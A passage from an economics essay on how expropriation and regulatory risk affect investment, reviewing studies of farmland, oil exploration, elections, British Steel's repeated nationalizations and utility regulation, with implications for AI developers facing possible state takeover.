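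Firms that had collateral to offer a bank reinvested no more than firms that didn't, and Russian and Ukrainian owners left profits worth about 12% of their annual sales uninvested, so a shortage of money doesn't explain the result.

The 39% could be too high or too low. A gloomy manager might both complain about officials and invest little, which would exaggerate the effect. The survey also missed every firm that had failed or had never opened because its owner was afraid, which would understate it. The paper does not establish which error was larger. Its measure also concerns bribes, which take part of the profit each year but leave the owner in charge, rather than the loss of the firm.

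### Farmland in China and Ghana

*Hazards of Expropriation* (Jacoby, Li and Rozelle, 2002) measures the risk of losing property directly. In rural China the village owns most farmland, and every few years its leaders take plots from some households and give them to others, partly to keep holdings equal as families grow. Farmers rarely know when this will happen. The paper uses 1995 data on 727 households in 31 villages of northeastern China, including how long each household had held each plot. From 2,898 plots, it estimates the yearly probability that a household would lose a plot it still held, which was about 11% for the median plot.

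They then looked at two kinds of fertilizer. Organic fertilizer, mostly manure and decayed plants, improves the soil for four or five years, so a farmer who loses the plot loses part of the benefit. Chemical fertilizer is used up in one season. If a farmer can lose the plot, the last unit of soil improvement must earn, each year and per dollar of cost,

r + δ + h,

where r is the interest rate, δ the rate at which the improvement wears off and h the takeover hazard. This is the earlier discount-rate formula with depreciation added and no compensation.

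When the hazard was a tenth higher (11% instead of 10%, say), farmers used about 3.7% less organic fertilizer, but their use of chemical fertilizer did not change measurably. This contrast is the study's best evidence that the risk itself reduced investment. Almost all the variation in risk was between villages, and farmers in high-risk villages might have been poorer or less skilled, but then they would probably have used less of both fertilizers. The same households also put more organic fertilizer, but not more chemical fertilizer, on their private plots, which village leaders mostly left alone.

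The loss to society from farmers' insecure tenure was very small. Jacoby and colleagues calculated that guaranteeing farmers their plots for 15 or 30 years would raise the value of the median plot by less than 1%. A 10% increase in organic fertilizer raised maize yields by only about 0.6%, so farmers could use a good deal less without losing much of the harvest. Plots also kept producing food after they changed hands, and the village, rather than the household, built the canals and terraces. Jacoby and colleagues acknowledge that village leaders may have taken on these projects because insecure farmers would not, and may have managed them badly, in which case the true loss would be higher.

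In a later paper on the same policy, *Reallocating wealth*, Leight (2013) instead describes the costs of insecure tenure as high. She used each village's history of reallocations to predict its farmers' current risk of losing their land. A rise in that risk reduced both farm inputs and output by around one standard deviation, a large effect. Her method assumes that past reallocations affect today's farming only through today's insecurity, so her estimate may be too high if villages that reallocate often differ in other ways that lower output. But she measured farm inputs in general, while the "less than 1%" counts only the gain from extra organic fertilizer.

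In southern Ghana the investment at risk matters more. Fertilizer is expensive there and land is fairly plentiful, so farmers restore the soil mainly by leaving it fallow for several years. Fallow land is easier for someone else to claim. *The profits of power* (2008) found that people outside the local networks of power were much more likely to lose land while it lay fallow, so they replanted much too early and lost a large part of their potential output.

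Goldstein and Udry compared plots belonging to the same person. People invested more in the plots on which their claim was more secure, so differences in skill, wealth or patience between farmers can't explain the result. Fallowing resembles the capability trigger in one way, because the investment itself makes a loss more likely. In Ghana, however, people who held local office had more secure land and left it fallow for longer.

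### Oil wells on either side of a border

Oil deposits don't stop at national borders, so land just inside one country should be about as promising as land just across the line. *Institutions and the Location of Oil Exploration* (Cust and Harding, 2020) uses this to separate the effect of institutions from that of geology. It compares exploration wells near borders in 88 countries, counting only wells drilled after the borders and institutions had formed, so that oil wealth could not have shaped either. In the 2017 draft, companies chose the side with better institutions 58% of the time. In another version, the figure is two times out of three.

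The effect on total drilling is harder to work out, because the border comparison alone doesn't show whether wells moved across the border or were never drilled. Suppose companies would drill 50 wells on each side if the two governments were equally good. A 58–42 split could mean that eight wells moved across the border, so the worse-governed country lost 16% of its wells and total drilling didn't change. It could also mean that the better-governed country kept its 50 wells while the other fell to 36, a 28% loss with no gain elsewhere. With a two-to-one split, the worse-governed country would lose between 33% and 50% of its wells.

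It also can't isolate the effect of expropriation risk, because a country with better institutions may have less corruption and more predictable taxes as well. Henning Bohn and Robert Deacon had earlier linked political stability to more oil exploration, but they compared whole countries, so differences in geology could also explain the result.

### When do states expropriate?

The management scholar Stephen Kobrin counted expropriations of foreign firms in developing countries from 1960 to 1979, treating all the firms a government forced out of one industry in a single year as one act. When the count was extended to 1985, it reached 598 acts in 79 countries. Of the more than 300 governments that held power in those countries over the period, 28 carried out 374 of the acts, or over 60%. An average rate for all countries would therefore be a poor guide to the risk under any one government.

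Minor (1994) found that expropriations kept falling from 1980 to 1992, as Kobrin had predicted, and thought they were unlikely to return soon. But the number rose again from the mid-1990s, though not to the level of the 1970s.

In *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector* (2011), Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin studied oil nationalizations around the world from 1960 to 2006 and found them more likely when oil prices were high and political institutions were weak. The state often runs an oil field less efficiently than the company did, so both sides could gain from a deal that left the company in place, but in their model such deals can still fail when the price is high. According to a summary on VoxEU, an economics website, the same country is also more likely to expropriate at times when its leaders face fewer constraints.

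Duncan (2006), in *Price or politics*, found the same link with price booms in the mineral industries of developing countries, but in his data democratic governments were more likely to expropriate. Apart from the period around independence, political and economic crises made no difference. He also found that expropriations in Australia and Canada came during price booms, despite both countries' courts and elections.

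Booms also make it harder to measure how much expropriation risk reduces investment. A high oil price makes companies want to drill more and also makes seizure more likely, so investment and risk can rise together even if the risk is holding investment back. The American proposals for public stakes in AI developers fit this pattern, since they came while the companies' values were rising rapidly, but they are only one case.

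### Elections in rich countries

Governments in rich countries seldom seize firms, so researchers there have mostly studied uncertainty about policy. *Political uncertainty and corporate investment cycles* (Julio and Yook, 2012) found that firms invested 4.8% less on average in national election years than in other years, after allowing for the state of the economy and the firms' own opportunities. The sample covered listed companies in 48 countries, most of them developed, from 1980 to 2005, and American companies made up a large part of it, according to the Cato Institute (2011).

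Other estimates are higher. Candace Jens, a finance professor at Tulane University, found that American firms cut capital investment by up to 15% before elections, according to the university's Freeman Magazine, though 15% is the largest effect rather than the typical one. Julio and Yook (2013), in *Policy Uncertainty, Irreversibility, and Cross-Border Flows of Capital*, found that American companies reduced investment in their foreign affiliates just before elections in the host country, and by more than firms reduced domestic investment. The drop was larger where governments often reversed policy and where the election result was hard to predict.

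Firms may cut back before an election because waiting lets them see who wins. Suppose a project will gain $2 billion if policy stays the same and lose $1 billion if a hostile government takes office, and the chance of a hostile government is 30%. Investing now is worth $1.1 billion on average. A firm that waits can drop the project in the bad case, so waiting is worth $1.4 billion on average, minus the cost of the delay. Waiting is better if the delay costs less than $0.3 billion. Much of the 4.8% may therefore be spending that firms postponed rather than cancelled.

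### Why the estimates differ

| Study | Who faced the risk | What the authors compared | Difference in investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson and colleagues | Start-ups in five post-communist countries | The least and most secure owners | 39% smaller share of profits reinvested |
| Jacoby and colleagues | Farmers in northeastern China | A hazard one-tenth higher | 3.7% less organic fertilizer |
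| Goldstein and Udry | Farmers in southern Ghana | Secure and insecure plots | Less fallowing, much lower output |
| Cust and Harding | Oil companies near borders | Better- and worse-governed sides | 28–50% fewer wells on the worse side |
| Julio and Yook | Listed firms in 48 countries | Election years and other years | 4.8% less capital spending |

Much of the spread in these estimates comes from measuring different-sized changes in risk. The eastern European figure compares the two ends of a scale, while the Chinese figure of 3.7% is for a small change in the risk of expropriation. It is therefore not evidence that Chinese farmers were less sensitive to that risk than Polish manufacturers.

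Firms can also change where they drill for oil more easily than how much they invest. Oil companies could drill across the border, whereas a Romanian factory owner who stopped reinvesting had to find another use for the money. Investment can therefore differ greatly between two places even if the total hardly falls.

The very small loss estimated in China measures harm to society, not the fall in investment. Farmers there did cut organic fertilizer, but it added little to the harvest. In Ghana, fallowing was the main way to keep the soil productive, so cutting it short did much more harm. The square-root example also shows that a large fall in investment can do little harm to society, since halving investment reduced society's net gain by only 9%.

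### What carries over to a rich firm with access to courts

An AI developer in the United States has legal protection that few of the owners in these studies had. The Chinese farmer who lost a plot got nothing for improving the soil, and officials don't refund bribes, but a developer could claim just compensation for a nationalization. The risk of a takeover matters only for the value the state doesn't pay for, so estimates from uncompensated settings exaggerate the effect of a paid nationalization. They are a closer guide to the effects of export orders, slow licences and demands for free shares, which, like the bribes in eastern Europe, take value every year and leave the managers in charge. An American firm can challenge these measures in court, though, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon.

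The difference between the two fertilizers should carry over to AI, because it depends on how long an asset lasts, not on the country. At the earlier figures of a 10% interest rate and a 7.1% annual hazard of takeover without compensation, a model that loses 90% of its value within a year has to earn only about 3% more to be worth building than it would without that risk, while a building that wears out at 5% a year has to earn 47% more. A developer that feared a takeover would therefore keep training models and cut back on buildings and power plants, unless training itself raised the risk, as it would under a capability trigger.

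Having plenty of cash would not remove the effect. Eastern European owners had spare profits but did not reinvest them in their firms, and Anthropic could also decide to hold on to the cash from its share sale. The border studies apply less well to AI developers, because an American company remains subject to American orders even if it puts its data centres in another country. The June directive to Anthropic also covered users abroad.

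The election studies cover the firms most similar to AI developers, large companies with shareholders and access to courts. But a firm knows more once an election is over, whereas a takeover threat may last for years, so waiting doesn't resolve it. A developer whose model loses its lead within months would also lose a lot by delaying. For both reasons, AI firms would probably postpone less investment than the 4.8% average. The studies don't measure how much a firm would cut if it expected to lose its business for good.

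No one has measured the risk of expropriation for AI developers either. Jacoby and colleagues could estimate it for Chinese farms because villages had reallocated thousands of plots, but there are no takeovers of AI developers to count. The evidence suggests that a small risk of takeover with compensation near market value would reduce investment modestly, mostly in long-lived assets. If the state could take a large share of the profits without paying, the eastern European result suggests that a cut of a third or more is plausible. But that result came from small firms that paid bribes in the 1990s and can't be used to forecast investment at OpenAI or Anthropic.

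## What happened to investment in British steel as its ownership changed?

British steel offers a rare test of whether the fear of a takeover reduces investment, because its owners twice spent years knowing that the Labour Party meant to nationalize them. Investment held up before the first nationalization, in the late 1940s, but dropped before the second, in the mid-1960s. Labour governments nationalized the industry in 1951 and 1967, and each time a later Conservative government sold most of it back to private owners. In July 2026 the state nationalized British Steel, the country's only maker of rail track.

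| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| February 1951 | Labour takes over the main steel companies under an Act of 1949 |
| From 1953 | The Conservatives sell most of them back to private owners |
| July 1967 | Labour merges the largest companies into the British Steel Corporation |
| December 1988 | The Conservatives sell the corporation on the stock market |
| 2007–2019 | Tata Steel of India, then the private equity firm Greybull Capital, own the business |
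| March 2020 | Jingye Group of China buys it out of insolvency |
| April 2025 | The state takes control, but Jingye keeps the shares |
| July 2026 | The state becomes the owner |

Today's British Steel is a small remaining part of the 1967 corporation. The corporation began with 250,000 employees, and the company had 4,052 permanent staff in January 2026, according to *Investigation into the government’s intervention in British Steel’s Scunthorpe site* (2026) by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog.

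### Investing under notice, 1945–1951

Labour won the July 1945 election on a manifesto that promised public ownership of iron and steel, so the owners had five and a half years' notice of the takeover, but they kept investing. In 1946 the industry's trade federation gave the government a development plan costing about £168 million. In 1947 several firms set up the Steel Company of Wales to build a large strip mill at Port Talbot, which would roll steel into thin sheet for cars and cans. The works opened in 1951, after the takeover. Britain's steel output rose from about 12 million tons in 1945 to 16 million in 1950.

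Owners probably kept investing partly because they expected the state to pay them. The 1949 Act gave shareholders government stock in exchange for their shares, mostly valuing the shares at earlier stock-market prices. In the square-root example, an owner who thought a takeover 90% likely and expected to be paid 90% of the firm's value would invest $83 billion instead of $100 billion. If the same owner expected only half the value, it would invest $30 billion. The steelmakers had to guess the terms until ministers published the Bill in 1948, whereas the laws covering British tram and electricity companies fixed in advance how a public authority could buy them out.

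The formula used past share prices, so a furnace that a firm paid for out of its 1950 profits could not raise the compensation. The incentive to invest should therefore have been weakest in the last two years before the takeover.

The threat of nationalization may also have encouraged some investment. A firm that modernized its works weakened Labour's argument that private owners had neglected them, and for a while Labour seemed undecided. In 1947 Herbert Morrison, a senior minister, negotiated with the industry over a compromise that would have left the companies in private hands. If owners invested to avoid nationalization, steel is an example of firms spending to make a takeover less likely.

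Post-war shortages make it hard to tell how much the threat of nationalization affected investment. Firms needed government licences to build, and machinery and labour were scarce. Suppose a company wanted to spend £40 million but could get licences and materials for only £30 million. If the threat cut the amount it wanted to spend to £32 million, it would still spend £30 million, and the investment figures would not show the effect.

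The first period of state ownership was too short to show much either. The companies kept their names and managers, and the Conservatives, who won the October 1951 election, stopped any reorganization while they prepared the sale. A steelworks takes years to plan and build, so private owners had already decided on most of what the industry built between 1951 and 1953.

### Selling the companies back

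The Iron and Steel Act 1953 created an agency to resell the companies, and an Iron and Steel Board to supervise the industry's capacity, prices, raw materials and research. *Reversing the Process of Nationalization* (1953), a journal article written as the law took effect, ended with the hope that the law would take steel out of party politics. But Labour promised to nationalize the industry again, so anyone who bought a company from the agency knew the state might take it over.

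The agency had still sold seven companies by February 1954, two through public share offers and five through private negotiation, according to Hansard (1954), the official record of Parliament. By 1957 it was selling interests in small companies, such as a half share in the Byfield Ironstone Company (Hansard, 1957).

One of these sales shows how a buyer could limit the risk. Vickers and Cammell Laird, which owned the English Steel Corporation, received £21.35 million when the state took it over and later paid £10 million to regain control. Kidron (1954), in *The Steel Scandal*, a polemic in a socialist journal, called this the best deal they had ever made. The £10 million bought only the voting shares, so the gap between the two sums does not measure a discount for takeover risk. The agency kept the preference shares and debentures, which are claims to fixed payments that rank ahead of ordinary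 shares. Vickers and Cammell Laird therefore ran the whole company with less than half as much of their own money at stake, and would lose less in a second nationalization on bad terms.

The agency never sold Richard Thomas & Baldwins, one of the industry's largest companies and biggest investors, which stayed in state hands until the 1967 nationalization absorbed it. Hansard's *Iron and Steel Industry* shows that the book value of the agency's holdings fell from £364.3 million in July 1953 to £155 million in July 1962. In the same exchange, an MP asked how ministers would sell the company now that its new Spencer works in south Wales was nearly complete. Fear of Labour may have kept buyers away, but they would also have had to take on a huge new plant in a year of weak demand.

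### The second wait, 1959–1967

Labour lost the 1959 election, won narrowly in October 1964 and won comfortably in March 1966. Steel owners in 1960 therefore had to guess at future elections, but by late 1966 they could be almost certain of a takeover. The industry's capital spending peaked in the early 1960s, fell steeply and was still low in 1966. The model predicts this pattern, but it could also have had other causes.

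Much of the peak in investment came from two strip mills, the Spencer works in Wales and Ravenscraig in Scotland, which both opened in 1962. Spending would have dropped after that whatever Labour did. Harold Macmillan's government wanted jobs in both Wales and Scotland, so in 1958 it chose to have two mills, and it lent money for both. State-owned Richard Thomas & Baldwins built the Spencer works, and Colvilles, a private firm, built Ravenscraig. Colvilles thus made a large investment despite the threat of nationalisation, but it did so with a state loan.

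Steel output fell by about a sixth between 1960 and 1962, which gave firms a good reason to postpone new furnaces. Output then reached record levels in 1964 and 1965 while investment stayed low, so weak demand can't explain the whole investment slump. Fear of nationalization might explain the rest, but so might spare capacity in the new mills.

The Iron and Steel Board also held investment down. It set maximum prices, which limited the profits that firms could reinvest, and it could refuse consent to large projects. But the Board had the same powers during the boom, so they alone can't explain why spending fell afterwards, unless the Board applied them more strictly.

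Steelmakers in the European Coal and Steel Community, which covered France, West Germany, Italy and the Benelux countries, also cut investment sharply after about 1963, although they weren't expecting nationalization. Part of the British fall was therefore probably due to a Europe-wide downturn. The Labour threat may have deepened the British fall, but these comparisons aren't enough to tell by how much.

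### The 1973 expansion plan

After 1967 the British Steel Corporation faced no threat of takeover, because the state already owned it. In February 1973 the Conservative government approved a ten-year plan for the corporation to spend £3 billion, or about £300 million a year, and concentrate production on five large sites. The plan was to raise its capacity from about 27 million tonnes a year to between 36 and 38 million by the early 1980s.

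Oil prices roughly quadrupled within a year, and demand for steel fell. The next Labour government delayed the closure of old works to protect jobs, so the corporation paid for new plant while it kept running the old. It made losses for the ten years to 1985–86, according to the National Audit Office. British steel output fell from about 28 million tonnes in 1970 to about 21 million in 1979, so the country did not need most of the planned extra capacity.

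The plan is a plausible case of overinvestment, meaning more spending than was best for society. But private steelmakers in other countries also expanded before 1974 on forecasts that proved too high. State ownership probably prolonged the mistake, because the Treasury kept paying and ministers had to answer to voters in towns that would lose their steelworks. The plan shows that removing the threat of a takeover can raise investment without making it worthwhile.

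### From privatization to Jingye

For most of the three decades after the 1988 sale, owners had little reason to fear nationalization, yet the industry shrank. Britain made 2.5 million tonnes of crude steel in 2025, less than a tenth of its 1970 output. High energy costs, worldwide overcapacity and the cost of cutting carbon emissions made British plants less attractive to invest in.

In 2019 the government declined to give Greybull £30 million to cover a cash shortfall, and British Steel went into insolvency. The state then paid £604 million to the Official Receiver, the public official who ran the company until a buyer appeared. Jingye bought it in 2020 for £30 million in cash, according to Jingye's accounts. Jingye promised to invest £1.2 billion, and it built a machine for casting steel billets, a plant to supply the forklift industry and a £10 million store for rails. It says it has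 since invested more than £1.2 billion to keep the steelworks running (Kirka, 2026, *‘British Steel now belongs to the British people’*), though that total may include money that covered losses.

Jingye made its largest planned investment conditional on state money. In September 2023 British Steel asked the government for £744 million towards two electric arc furnaces, which melt scrap and emit less carbon than blast furnaces. That was about 60% of the £1.25 billion Jingye later said they would cost. In March 2025 the government made a final offer of £500 million, the same sum it had granted Tata at Port Talbot. Jingye refused it the next day. It said it was losing £700,000 a day and planned to close both working blast furnaces at Scunthorpe, the last in Britain.

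Here Jingye had leverage over the state. A blast furnace is costly and complicated to restart once it has cooled, and officials estimated that closure could cost the local economy up to £802 million over five years. Network Rail, which runs the rail tracks, would have faced £300 million in extra costs over two years. But Jingye could not use this leverage for long, because it was also losing money every day.

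Jingye's reluctance to invest seems to have had little to do with fear of a takeover, since even officials did not expect one. On 28 March 2025 they advised ministers not to stop the company from closing the furnaces, and the business department said it had no budget or legal power to intervene. Three days later the department learned that British Steel's raw material orders were being cancelled or diverted. On Saturday 12 April Parliament passed the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025 in one day. The lack of a legal trigger for a takeover therefore gives an AI developer only limited reassurance, although Congress would find it harder to pass such a law in a day.

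### Control without ownership

The 2025 Act let the business secretary instruct the company to keep its furnaces running. The government barred Jingye's representatives from the site and blocked their access to the company's accounts, although Jingye still owned all the shares. By 31 January 2026 the department had put £359.3 million into British Steel, almost all of it spent on daily operations.

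| Use of the state's money, April 2025 to January 2026 | £ million |
|---|---|
| Raw materials | 208.9 |
| Other operating costs | 60.7 |
| Staff | 56.8 |
| Energy | 31.7 |
| Investment projects | 1.2 |

Investment took about one pound in every 300 that the state spent on the company, or roughly one day's spending. The table leaves out any investment that British Steel paid for from its own sales. The department told the auditors that it was avoiding projects that a long-term transformation might not need. Ministers had meant to settle the company's future by the end of July 2025 but did not. Steel production fell short of its target almost every week, partly because of old equipment and a lack of past investment in maintenance.

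For fifteen months, Jingye had no power to invest and the state had not decided whether it would keep the works. The investment model leaves out this pause because it treats a takeover as a single event in which one owner replaces another. A state that took control of an AI developer before settling who would own it could cause a similar pause.

### Who owns British Steel now, and on what terms?

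The state took ownership of British Steel on 16 July 2026, the day after the Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Act 2026 became law, and still owned it in early December. Blair McDougall, a business minister, told the Commons that an independent valuer, to be appointed under regulations made in the autumn, would decide the compensation, which "could be nil", according to Hansard's *British Steel* (2026). In early September the UK Parliament's *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Act 2026 Work packageable things* listed two sets of regulations under the Act, neither of them about compensation.

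The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reports in *China's Jingye Group demands full compensation from UK over British Steel nationalization* (2026) that Jingye calls the compensation on offer "virtually zero" and has begun consultations under the investment treaty between Britain and China. The consultancy Deloitte writes that Jingye had rejected a British offer of up to £100 million. That sum is about 8% of what Jingye says it invested, but more than three times what it paid for the company.

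Neither comparison gives the compensation rate, which depends on what the company was worth when the state took it. If a loss-making steelworks is worth nothing, paying its owner nothing is full compensation, however much the owner has spent on it. The auditors' report includes British Steel's own projection that its liabilities would exceed its assets by £866 million by June 2026. But up to £615 million of those liabilities would be money the state had put in since taking control, which the 2025 Act classes as a debt to the Crown. Without that debt the shortfall would be about £250 million, though the furnaces would probably have gone cold if the state had not put the money in.

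The valuation rules also became more specific after the state had taken control. Hansard's *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Bill* describes House of Lords amendments that ensure the valuer takes environmental and safety liabilities into account. A private buyer would subtract those costs too, so the change may be fair. But Jingye invested years before it could know this formula, which is the uncertainty that the commitment problem creates.

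Jingye said the nationalization had damaged the government's credibility and alarmed international investors, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese company demands compensation from UK over British Steel nationalisation* (2026). Jingye has an interest in saying this because it is seeking compensation. The CBI (2026), which represents British employers, accepted the takeover as a last resort but warned about the cost of compensation and the harm to future investment.

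Alan Lovell, a turnaround specialist, became British Steel's chair on 14 September, according to Salvador (2026) in *Alan Lovell takes over as British Steel chair as government pursues turnaround*. The company has since bought the assets of Liberty Merchant Bar, a Scunthorpe rolling business that suspended operations in 2024. It has not decided whether to restart the mill, according to SteelOrbis' *British Steel acquires Liberty Merchant Bar assets in Scunthorpe*. Ministers still want private companies to invest alongside the state, and MPs debated a duty to look for a private buyer, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Bill*. A future owner would have to consider that the state has nationalized this business three times.

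### How far can one industry support a causal claim?

Low investment can cause a takeover as well as result from the fear of one. Labour nationalized steel partly because it believed private owners had invested too little, and the state took control in 2025 because the owner was about to stop making steel from ore. Takeovers would therefore tend to follow weak investment even if no owner feared them.

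The two waiting periods also differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of the takeover threat. Shortages limited what firms could build in the 1940s, while in the 1960s firms had new mills, spare capacity and several years of political uncertainty. The first period shows that a widely expected takeover need not stop investment when owners expect payment near market value, though the threat may still have had some effect.

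A comparison between firms would be a better test. The 1967 Act nationalised only companies that had made at least 475,000 tons of crude steel in the year to June 1964. If the threat of nationalisation reduced investment, companies above that threshold should have cut back more than those below it once the government had announced it. The comparison would need care, because many of the smaller firms made special steels for different customers, so their investment might have moved differently anyway.

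## Why do utilities invest when regulators could take their returns?

British steelmakers feared losing their companies, but the owners of a water, electricity or telephone network can lose most of their investment and still keep the company, because a public regulator usually limits the prices they charge. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on a water network. Running it costs $50 million a year, and the owners need another $100 million a year to recover their money with a normal profit. Once the pipes are in the ground, the regulator can set prices that bring in only $60 million a year. The company will keep operating, since it still earns $10 million more than its running costs and nobody would pay much for used pipes. But the owners now get $10 million a year instead of $100 million, so they have lost about 90% of the value of their investment.

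Economists call it regulatory hold-up when a regulator takes a utility's returns after the utility has invested. Pablo Spiller's *Institutions and Regulatory Commitment in Utilities Privatization* (1992) gave two reasons why utilities are especially exposed to it. Their assets are of little use for anything else, and most of the public buys what they sell, so low prices win votes. Many factories, by contrast, own general-purpose equipment or sell abroad. Spiller argued that this difference was why developing countries had privatized many factories but few utilities. He didn't blame a shortage of capital, because Chile's private power companies were investing $2 billion with little foreign ownership.

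### What restrains the regulator

In the United States, investors' main protection is constitutional. In *Federal Power Commission v. Hope Natural Gas* (1944), the Supreme Court said that a utility's owners should earn about as much as on other investments of similar risk, and enough for the company to keep its credit and attract capital. The Court judged prices by their overall result, so regulators could choose their own method of calculation, and it upheld a price cut.

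The right to a fair return protects a utility as a whole but not each of its projects, as *Duquesne Light Co. v. Barasch* (1989) showed. Duquesne, a Pennsylvania power company, had spent about $35 million planning nuclear plants that it later cancelled. The state's regulator accepted that the spending had been sensible and let the company recover it from customers. But a new state law barred charges for plants that were not in service, and the Supreme Court let the loss stand because Duquesne's total return was still reasonable. The Court warned that a state might break the Constitution if it switched between methods of setting rates so that investors bore the losses on bad projects without getting the gains on good ones. Lawrence Kolbe and William Tye (1991), in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, wrote that decisions of this period might retroactively rewrite the rules on which investors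 had relied.

British regulators use a regulatory asset base, a running total of what investors have put into a network and not yet got back. The regulator adds approved new spending, subtracts depreciation and usually adjusts the total for inflation. It then sets prices that cover running costs, depreciation and a return on the total. For example, a network with an asset base of £10 billion, running costs of £600 million, 4% depreciation and a 5% return could collect £1.5 billion a year. A regulator could still cut the asset base, but the cut would be visible to everyone, and lenders would probably charge more to every company under the same regulator.

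A licence can also set out how the regulator will control prices. After Britain privatized its telephone company in 1984, the regulator could change the licence only if the company consented or a separate competition authority found that the existing terms harmed the public. For energy companies, Britain replaced the consent rule in 2011 with a right of appeal to the competition authority. *Regulation, Institutions, and Commitment in the British Telecommunications Sector* (Spiller and Vogelsang, 1994) reports that telecoms investment jumped even though Britain had little experience of regulating private utilities and offered no constitutional protection against its regulators. Constitutional protection is therefore not essential, although new digital technology also gave the company reasons to invest.

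### When a regulator gains from keeping its promise

Gilbert and Newbery (1994), in *The Dynamic Efficiency of Regulatory Constitutions*, modelled regulation as a repeated game between a utility that faces uncertain demand and a regulator who is tempted to underpay it for past investment. As in Thomas and Worrall's model of expropriation, the promise holds only while the later loss from breaking it outweighs the immediate gain. For example, suppose a price cut would save customers $100 million once, but the utility would then stop investing, and worse service would cost them $20 million in every later year. If the regulator values each year at a fraction d of the year before, it keeps the promise when

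20d / (1 − d) ≥ 100,

which requires d to be at least 0.83. Now suppose the courts guarantee part of the return, so that the regulator could save customers only $40 million by breaking its promise. The utility would still stop investing, so the later harm is the same, but d now has to be only 0.67. A regulator who values next year at 75% of this year would break the promise without the courts and keep it with them. Gilbert and Newbery's result is similar. A constitutional commitment to an adequate return on sensible investment supports efficient investment over a wider range of conditions.

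They also found that regulating the return on capital works better than regulating the price, if the regulator can't pay the utility subsidies that vary with circumstances. For example, a utility with a fixed price might earn 16% when demand is strong and 4% when it is weak, and need 10% on average. If good and bad years are equally common and the regulator cuts the return in good years to 10%, the average falls to 7%. Regulating the return avoids the high profits that tempt officials to intervene.

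Promises about long-lived assets are also harder to keep than promises about assets that need constant replacement, because customers take longer to suffer when investment in them stops. Pipes last for decades, so a utility that stops investing may still provide good service for years. In the example without court protection, if the $20 million yearly harm started five years later, the regulator would need a d of about 0.90 to keep its promise.

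### Telephone companies in five countries

*The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment* (Levy and Spiller, 1994) compared privatized telephone companies in Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom. It found that very different regulatory procedures could work if something restrained officials from acting arbitrarily. Without that restraint, long-term investment didn't happen. According to *The Institutions of Regulation*, the study's main point is that rules on prices and entry start to matter only once officials' discretion is effectively limited.

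Jamaica had tried both private and public ownership of its telephone company before selling it in the late 1980s. The British firm Cable and Wireless came to control the company. In 1988 the government granted the company five exclusive licences for 25 years, with an option for 25 more. The licences allowed an after-tax return on equity of 17.5–20%, enough for owners who reinvest their profits to double their money in about four years.

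Spiller argues for such detailed licences on the grounds that courts in many developing countries defer to officials on administrative matters but enforce contracts. If a licence counts as a contract, the government can't change it alone. Argentina, by contrast, left officials wide discretion when it privatized its telephone network, and only three outside investors wanted to take it over.

In *Regulation, institutions and commitment*, Spiller and Sampson reported that Jamaica's telephone service had become much better and the sector more dynamic. Critics objected to the monopoly and the high return, but Spiller and Sampson defended the licences as a second-best option given the country's institutions, because a more flexible system would have given officials more room to break their promises.

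Spiller had warned that such a high return and such a long monopoly might tempt a later government to renegotiate. In 1999 the government negotiated an early end to the monopoly, and the company had a say in how it ended. But according to the regulator's *Evaluation of CWJ's Tariff Application 2000/2001 and Recommendations* (2000), the Telecommunications Act 2000 kept the old rule on returns in force until price caps replaced it in April 2001. The guarantee thus lasted about 13 of the first 25 years it was meant to cover.

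This evidence comes from case studies of five countries that differed in many other ways. Telephone companies in developing countries also had long waiting lists, so a private owner might have invested heavily even with weaker protection. Levy and Spiller thought that in some countries public ownership might be the only feasible way to run a utility, because no private investor would believe the state's promises.

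### Did American power companies stop building?

In the 1980s, American power companies finished many nuclear plants late and far over budget, after the demand they had forecast failed to appear. State regulators let them charge customers for only part of the cost, disallowing about $19 billion. Utilities cancelled many plans for further plants.

Regulators who disallowed the costs of plants may have been punishing bad management, or they may have been exploiting the fact that the plants were already built. Lyon and Mayo (2005), in *Regulatory Opportunism and Investment Behavior*, tested for exploitation by looking at all the utilities under the same regulator, including those that had lost nothing. If investors took a disallowance as proof that the regulator would break its promises, rather than as a penalty for one company's mistakes, the regulator's other utilities should also have invested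 less. Lyon and Mayo found little evidence of such opportunism.

So a loss of billions of dollars doesn't necessarily frighten investors in other companies if they think the owner was at fault. The test is limited, though, because utilities have a legal duty to serve their customers and can't cut investment as freely as a manufacturer can. A scare that affected utilities in every state equally would also be hard to detect by comparing states.

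### Sharing networks with competitors in Europe

A government can also take part of a network's value by making the owner rent it to competitors at a regulated price. European countries imposed such access rules on their former telephone monopolies from the late 1990s. *Regulation and Investment in Network Industries* (2012) studied the effect on more than 70 operators in 20 EU countries from 1997 to 2006. Grajek and Röller scored each country between 0 and 1 by how many of five access rules it had adopted, and measured networks by the value of the operators' land, buildings and equipment.

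Regulators may respond to investment as well as influence it, so a simple comparison can mislead. Grajek and Röller used the rules in similar EU countries and each government's political position to isolate changes in regulation that investment had not caused. They found no significant effect until they made this correction. With the correction, they found that an increase of half a point in the regulation score, about the rise in older EU members between 1997 and 2002, reduced the former monopolies' networks and increased their competitors' combined network. Each competitor probably built less, but there were more of them. Grajek and Röller estimated the net loss at €16.4 billion, or almost 23% of the infrastructure.

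That loss looks too large because the calculation treats changes in logarithms as percentages, which works only for small changes. The long-run estimates are a fall of 0.47 for the former monopolies and a rise of 0.96 for competitors, which mean a fall of about 37% and a rise of about 160%, not 47% and 96%. Applied to the same average networks, the corrected figures reduce the net loss to about 5%, though the former monopolies still lose more than a third of their networks.

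The same data contain direct evidence of a commitment problem. Regulators adopted more access rules after the former monopoly had expanded its network, which punished it for investing. The effect was small: a 10% larger network raised the score by only about 0.015. The estimate is also uncertain because the method only weakly predicted the size of the former monopolies' networks. According to Grajek and Röller's slides, the research was initiated and supported by Deutsche Telekom, Germany's former monopoly, which stood to gain from looser access rules.

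### When a guaranteed return leads to too much investment

Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson's *Behavior of the Firm under Regulatory Constraint* (1962) described the opposite danger, that a utility may invest too much. Suppose a utility can raise capital at 8% and the regulator allows it to earn 10%. Every extra $100 million of equipment can then raise its annual profit by up to $2 million, even if it could have met demand more cheaply by hiring staff or paying customers to use less power at peak times.

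In their model, a utility whose profits the regulator limits in this way acts as though capital cost

r − λ(s − r) / (1 − λ),

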